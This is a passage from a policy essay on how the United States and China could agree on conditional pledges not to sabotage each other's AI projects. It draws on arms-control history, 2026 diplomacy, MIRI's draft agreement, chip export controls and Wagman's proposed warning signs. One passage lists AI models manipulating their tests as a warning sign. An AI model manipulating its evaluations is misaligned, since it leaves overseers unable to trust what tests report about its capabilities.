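| US nuclear assurance, 2010 | Use or threat of nuclear weapons | Membership of the NPT and compliance with non-proliferation duties | Washington | No nuclear use; conventional attacks on Iran, a state Washington considers non-compliant |
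| Syria, 2013 | Strikes over chemical weapons (implied) | Chemical disarmament | OPCW for the facts, Security Council for the response | Large stockpile removed; chemical attacks continued; strikes in 2017 and 2018 |
| Libya, 2003 | Never clearly stated | Nuclear and chemical disarmament | The United States and Britain, with international inspectors | Better relations, then intervention in 2011 over another matter |
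| India–Pakistan, 1988 | Attacks on nuclear installations | None | None | No confirmed attack on a listed site; lists exchanged every year since 1992 |

The promises that lasted named a fairly definite act, whereas in Libya and Syria the other side had to guess which acts the promise ruled out. The promising states also had other strong reasons to avoid the acts named in the definite promises, so these cases don't show whether the promises lasted because of their clear wording or because of those reasons.

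Restraint is weak evidence that a promise made a difference if restraint was likely anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that an effective promise raises the chance of restraint in a given case from 90% to 95%. Someone who starts out 50% confident that promises have this effect, and then sees restraint in four separate cases, should become only about 55% confident.

Counting successes doesn't help much either. If Cuba, the nuclear assurance and Syria before the new chemical attacks count as promises kept, and Libya as one broken, three of the four were kept. Even with a random sample of conditional promises, that result would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the true success rate. These cases are not a random sample, because people remember crises that ended dramatically and forget quiet bargains. A Western lawyer might also count Libya as a promise kept,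 which would make it four out of four.

AI also differs from these cases, mostly in ways that make the bargain harder. In 1962 Soviet officers controlled the missiles, so Khrushchev could order the missiles home. Private companies own most frontier AI projects, so B's government might sign a pledge in good faith and then have to force a company to keep it. If some of B's chips were in another country, that country could refuse to admit inspectors, as Castro did.

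AI development could also outpace diplomacy. The submarine tender left 22 days after Kissinger's memo on Cienfuegos, which was quick for diplomacy. In 22 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform almost 80 times as many operations as MIRI's agreement allows in one run. The meaning of "offensive weapon" also changed little from decade to decade, whereas a compute cap might need revising every year.

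Compliance with AI development limits may also be harder to verify. American sailors could count missiles on ships, and a chemical attack leaves visible victims, but a forbidden training run might leave no sign outside the building except high electricity use.

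## How the United States and China could reach such a pledge

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI development, so they would have to build a conditional pledge almost from scratch. The table shows three ways they could reach one.

| Route | Trust | Legal step | Checking | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state declares first and invites a reply | The other state has to believe a promise that cost little to make | A public statement by a leader or foreign minister | Satellites and spying | Days |
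| Both issue matching declarations | Each has to believe the other means the same thing | Two statements with agreed wording | The same, plus any information they volunteer | Months |
| The promise becomes a clause in a verified agreement | Each has to let the other's inspectors in | A treaty or other formal agreement | Inspections and instruments | Years |

### Declaring first

Suppose the United States is state A and goes first. The president could announce that it will not sabotage Chinese AI projects while no Chinese training run exceeds 10^27 FLOP. If suitably worded, the pledge would legally bind the United States but place no duty on China. The United States would have no inspectors in China, so it might do better to choose a limit it could roughly check from outside, such as the size of data centers.

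On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy made a conditional declaration of this kind, saying that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so." Eight weeks later the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning such tests. But they had agreed to negotiate before he spoke, and the United States could detect an atmospheric explosion without entering Soviet territory.

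A first declaration about AI might be cheap talk, meaning a statement that a speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true. Even a state that planned to sabotage Chinese projects would have good reason to make the declaration, because China might then guard those projects less carefully.

An invented example shows how little an announcement alone might achieve. In it, China thinks the United States is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive. A restrained United States would attack 45% of the time if China cheated and 5% if China complied, while an aggressive one would attack 55% of the time either way. If China would lose 100 from an attack and gain 30 by cheating, it does better to comply only when it is more than 75% sure that the United States is restrained. If every restrained state and 90% of aggressive ones would make the announcement, hearing it raises China's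 confidence from 50% to just 53%.

The United States could also take a step that most aggressive states would avoid, such as opening its data centers to Chinese inspectors or depositing chips abroad that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. If only 30% of aggressive states would take such a step, China's confidence would rise to 77%, which is barely enough.

B could learn roughly where A's limit is from even a non-binding declaration. A might declare a stricter limit than the one it would actually attack over, but B would at least have a specific limit to question.

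### Declaring together

The United States and China could issue matching declarations, so that neither has to go first or have its legislature ratify a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing this way in late 1958, without inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, after complaining that France, a Western ally outside the arrangement, had started testing. The pause lasted almost three years, but the declarations gave little protection once one side wanted to resume testing.

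Two governments can also publish similar statements and mean different things. After the September 2026 summit, the American text referred to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, whereas MIRI uses it for systems far beyond any that exist. The difference matters little in an agreement to talk, but a promise not to sabotage "super intelligence projects" could protect the whole AI industry under the first meaning and nothing under the second.

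### Agreeing on limits and inspections

A verified agreement would rely least on either government's word, but it would take longest. Harack and colleagues thought adequate checks on data centers would need about five years of serious work. A US treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but a successor could usually leave such an agreement more easily than a treaty.

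The United States and China could take these routes in sequence. They could declare now that they won't use force against each other's civilian data centers, then add a promise not to carry out covert sabotage once they had limits they could check. This would delay the harder promise, but China wouldn't have to reveal all its sites in exchange for a declaration alone.

### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

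None of the understandings that Washington and Beijing had announced by early December 2026 is a promise not to attack AI projects.

The year's diplomacy began with Trump's visit to China in May. That month, Fudan University (2026) published an assessment that called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and credited the summit with putting the subject into a more practical framework. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two teams held their AI talks during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

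Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item covers the incident channel and the AI dialogue, whose next exchange is due in November. The list contains no development limits and no promise about sabotage.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American wording on AI, which also contains neither of these things. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid escalating by accident.

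The incident channel could still help a future pledge survive, because either government could use it to explain an accidental break-in before the other mistook it for sabotage. But so far the channel is little more than an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*). A finance official would need engineers and the model's logs to show convincingly that a break-in was accidental.

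On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Exchanging testing practices might eventually give the two countries a shared test for a capability limit, though they would first have to show each other how they test.

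Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as covering the launch of any "major military operation," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

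Even the broader American version would allow sabotage that a human orders. Under the narrower version, corrupting a training run might not count as a major operation.

Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework could provide the neutral inspectors that a pledge between two rivals would otherwise lack. But it would need American support, and Trump had warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

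Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### MIRI's staged path

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its agreement all at once. In its summary of the November draft, it describes a path that starts with a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries would begin tracking AI chips and research at home, share a limited amount of information, and start work on verification methods.

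Next, the two countries would set up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. They would periodically disclose the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits and test the verification methods together, then turn the results into an international agreement and try to persuade the remaining countries to join.

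The opening commitment would overlap only slightly with a pledge not to sabotage AI projects. Governments might not count data centers as critical infrastructure. Even if they did, a promise about how they use AI would not rule out missile strikes or human hackers corrupting a training run. The commitment also wouldn't depend on China or the United States keeping to any development limit. To turn it into the conditional pledge, the two governments would have to name AI projects as protected targets, cover other means of attack, and later add the limits.

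The two governments have not followed MIRI's order. They have agreed on a communication channel, which belongs to the middle stage of MIRI's path, without announcing the commitment on cyberattacks that comes first. They have assigned the channel to economic officials. Taking the steps out of order need not be a mistake, since a channel is useful without any promise, but it makes September's progress look further along the path than it is.

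Advance notice of training runs seems a particularly useful step. If China announced a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP and American satellite images showed a site of about the right size operating for about the right time, Washington would have some evidence that Chinese declarations were honest before either government had risked much by relying on them. A few accurate notices would be weak evidence, because a state planning to cheat later would want to send accurate ones at first.

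MIRI thinks a frightening near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger among officials could make governments move quickly. But a crisis would be a bad time to design inspections, and early work on chip tracking and verification is valuable partly because it would give frightened governments an alternative to an attack.

### Enforcing limits without threatening an attack

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) suggest a different source of pressure in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal in which both countries slow frontier AI development. Throttling presumably means holding back China's AI industry by restricting what it can buy, above all chips. Washington can already do this. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under license. Three days before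 the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.

Trade restrictions are less likely than sabotage to start a war, and Washington can lift them, but they mostly affect future computing capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a million H100-equivalents and adds 80,000 a month, three-quarters of them imported. If imports stopped for six months, it would have 1.12 million instead of 1.48 million, about 24% fewer. It could still finish a forbidden training run on the chips it had. Cutting off China's access to rented computing abroad could work much faster, because a provider can close an account in a day.

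Washington's leverage also shrinks if China stops needing American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up this effort. If they are right, the threat of restrictions would be most effective in the near term and would weaken each time Washington used it.

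A threat to throttle China's chip supply, like a threat of sabotage, needs to come with an assurance. China has a reason to accept limits only if it expects better access to chips when it complies than when it doesn't. That is hard to believe while Bessent says that American companies must keep their lead. An offer to sell a stated number of chips each quarter, for as long as inspectors found no breach, would be more convincing than a general promise to relax controls.

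Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on what to slow or pause when they appear. The possible signs Wagman lists include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing use. The slowdowns or pauses would begin before a model reached a dangerous capability and would apply only to specified kinds of development.

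This avoids having to negotiate a permanent speed limit and gives more warning than a limit set at full automation. The jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work during 2026 would surely have set off such a warning. However, a foreign government could not see some of the signs from outside, such as a model manipulating its tests.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and the penalties heavy enough that compliance makes sense. The Financial Action Task Force, where she formerly chaired a risk group, offers a model for imposing penalties without force. It sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere warier of doing business with them. A similar list for AI could make chip suppliers and cloud companies cautious, but the threat of being listed would probably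 matter less to the United States or China than to a small country that depends on foreign banks.

| Means | Speed | Reversibility | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Minutes for a missile; possibly months for covert work | Low if it destroys hardware, higher if it only interrupts a run | Can reach a run already under way, but risks retaliation |
| Throttling trade | Days for rented computing; months or years for chip supplies | High at first, lower once the rival has built its own supply | Depends on how much the rival still needs to buy |
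| Agreed brakes | Hours if the developer cooperates | High | Little against a refusal unless it carries a penalty |

These means suit different breaches. Brakes could handle a model that turned out more capable than its developer expected, and throttling could penalize a state that kept refusing inspections. Neither would reliably stop a determined government from finishing a training run in a few weeks, the case MAIM's supporters have in mind. They also wouldn't remove China's fear of sabotage unless the deal included a pledge against it.

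### Second place and first place

Goldstein and Salib think China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The choice of limit therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the largest American training run so far used 8 × 10^26 operations and the largest Chinese one used 2 × 10^26 (both figures are invented). Freezing each country at its present level would preserve a four-to-one gap, while a common cap of 10^27 would let the largest Chinese run grow fivefold and the largest American one grow by a quarter.

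China would find the common cap much easier to accept, but the United States would give up most of its lead in training. Bessent called that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American officials would have to decide that letting China draw level at the cap was safer than keeping their lead with no cap on either country. If they expected to stay ahead indefinitely, they would probably refuse.

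Trump has been reluctant to slow AI development. Lonergan quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins," and in September he said he didn't want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. American officials were nonetheless discussing guardrails with China at the time, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace by early October, so a president who wanted limits could expect some support from the industry.

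Chinese officials sound more willing to cooperate. Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway," according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But in its current five-year plan, Beijing also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Beijing gives up little by calling for human control, and such calls don't show that it would accept a cap or admit inspectors.

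Chinese suspicion of American motives would be another obstacle. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter controls to follow. The November chip restrictions will not have changed their minds. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Beijing might therefore see an American proposal for limits as one more restriction, unless it applied equally to American companies.

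### Companies and countries outside the deal

Because private companies run most frontier projects, each government would need the legal power to inspect developers and stop training runs. Wagman adds that independent evaluators inside American companies, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, would not alone convince Beijing that no American laboratory was secretly continuing development. Chinese inspectors or a neutral agency would also need some access.

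Yang objects to treating AI like nuclear weapons because only a few states have nuclear arsenals, and they keep them in known places under chains of command. Between February and September 2026, Chinese models went from a small minority to a majority of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models. Yang's objection is strong against limits on how people use AI, but weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, which still need big data centers that few countries have.

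Other countries could complicate the pledge. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South. If a Chinese company trained a model in one of them, the United States and China would have to settle whether the run counted toward China's limit and whether the American promise not to sabotage covered the site. Defining projects by who controls the work, wherever the chips are, would prevent companies from escaping the limit by training abroad, but the host country would still have to admit inspectors.

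MIRI's draft doesn't oblige members to enforce its ban against non-members, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. Those measures can include attacks, so a state that never agreed to the limits could be threatened with attack without having been promised anything. Washington and Beijing could instead offer non-members the same terms they gave each other, including protection from sabotage and access to chips.

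The United States and China would also need to decide what happens if a third country exceeds the cap. If that automatically released both from their commitments, a single training run elsewhere would end their restraint, much as French nuclear tests gave Moscow a reason to complain in 1961. If they instead agreed to consult first and raise the cap by the same amount for both, they could respond while keeping the inspections and the pledge.
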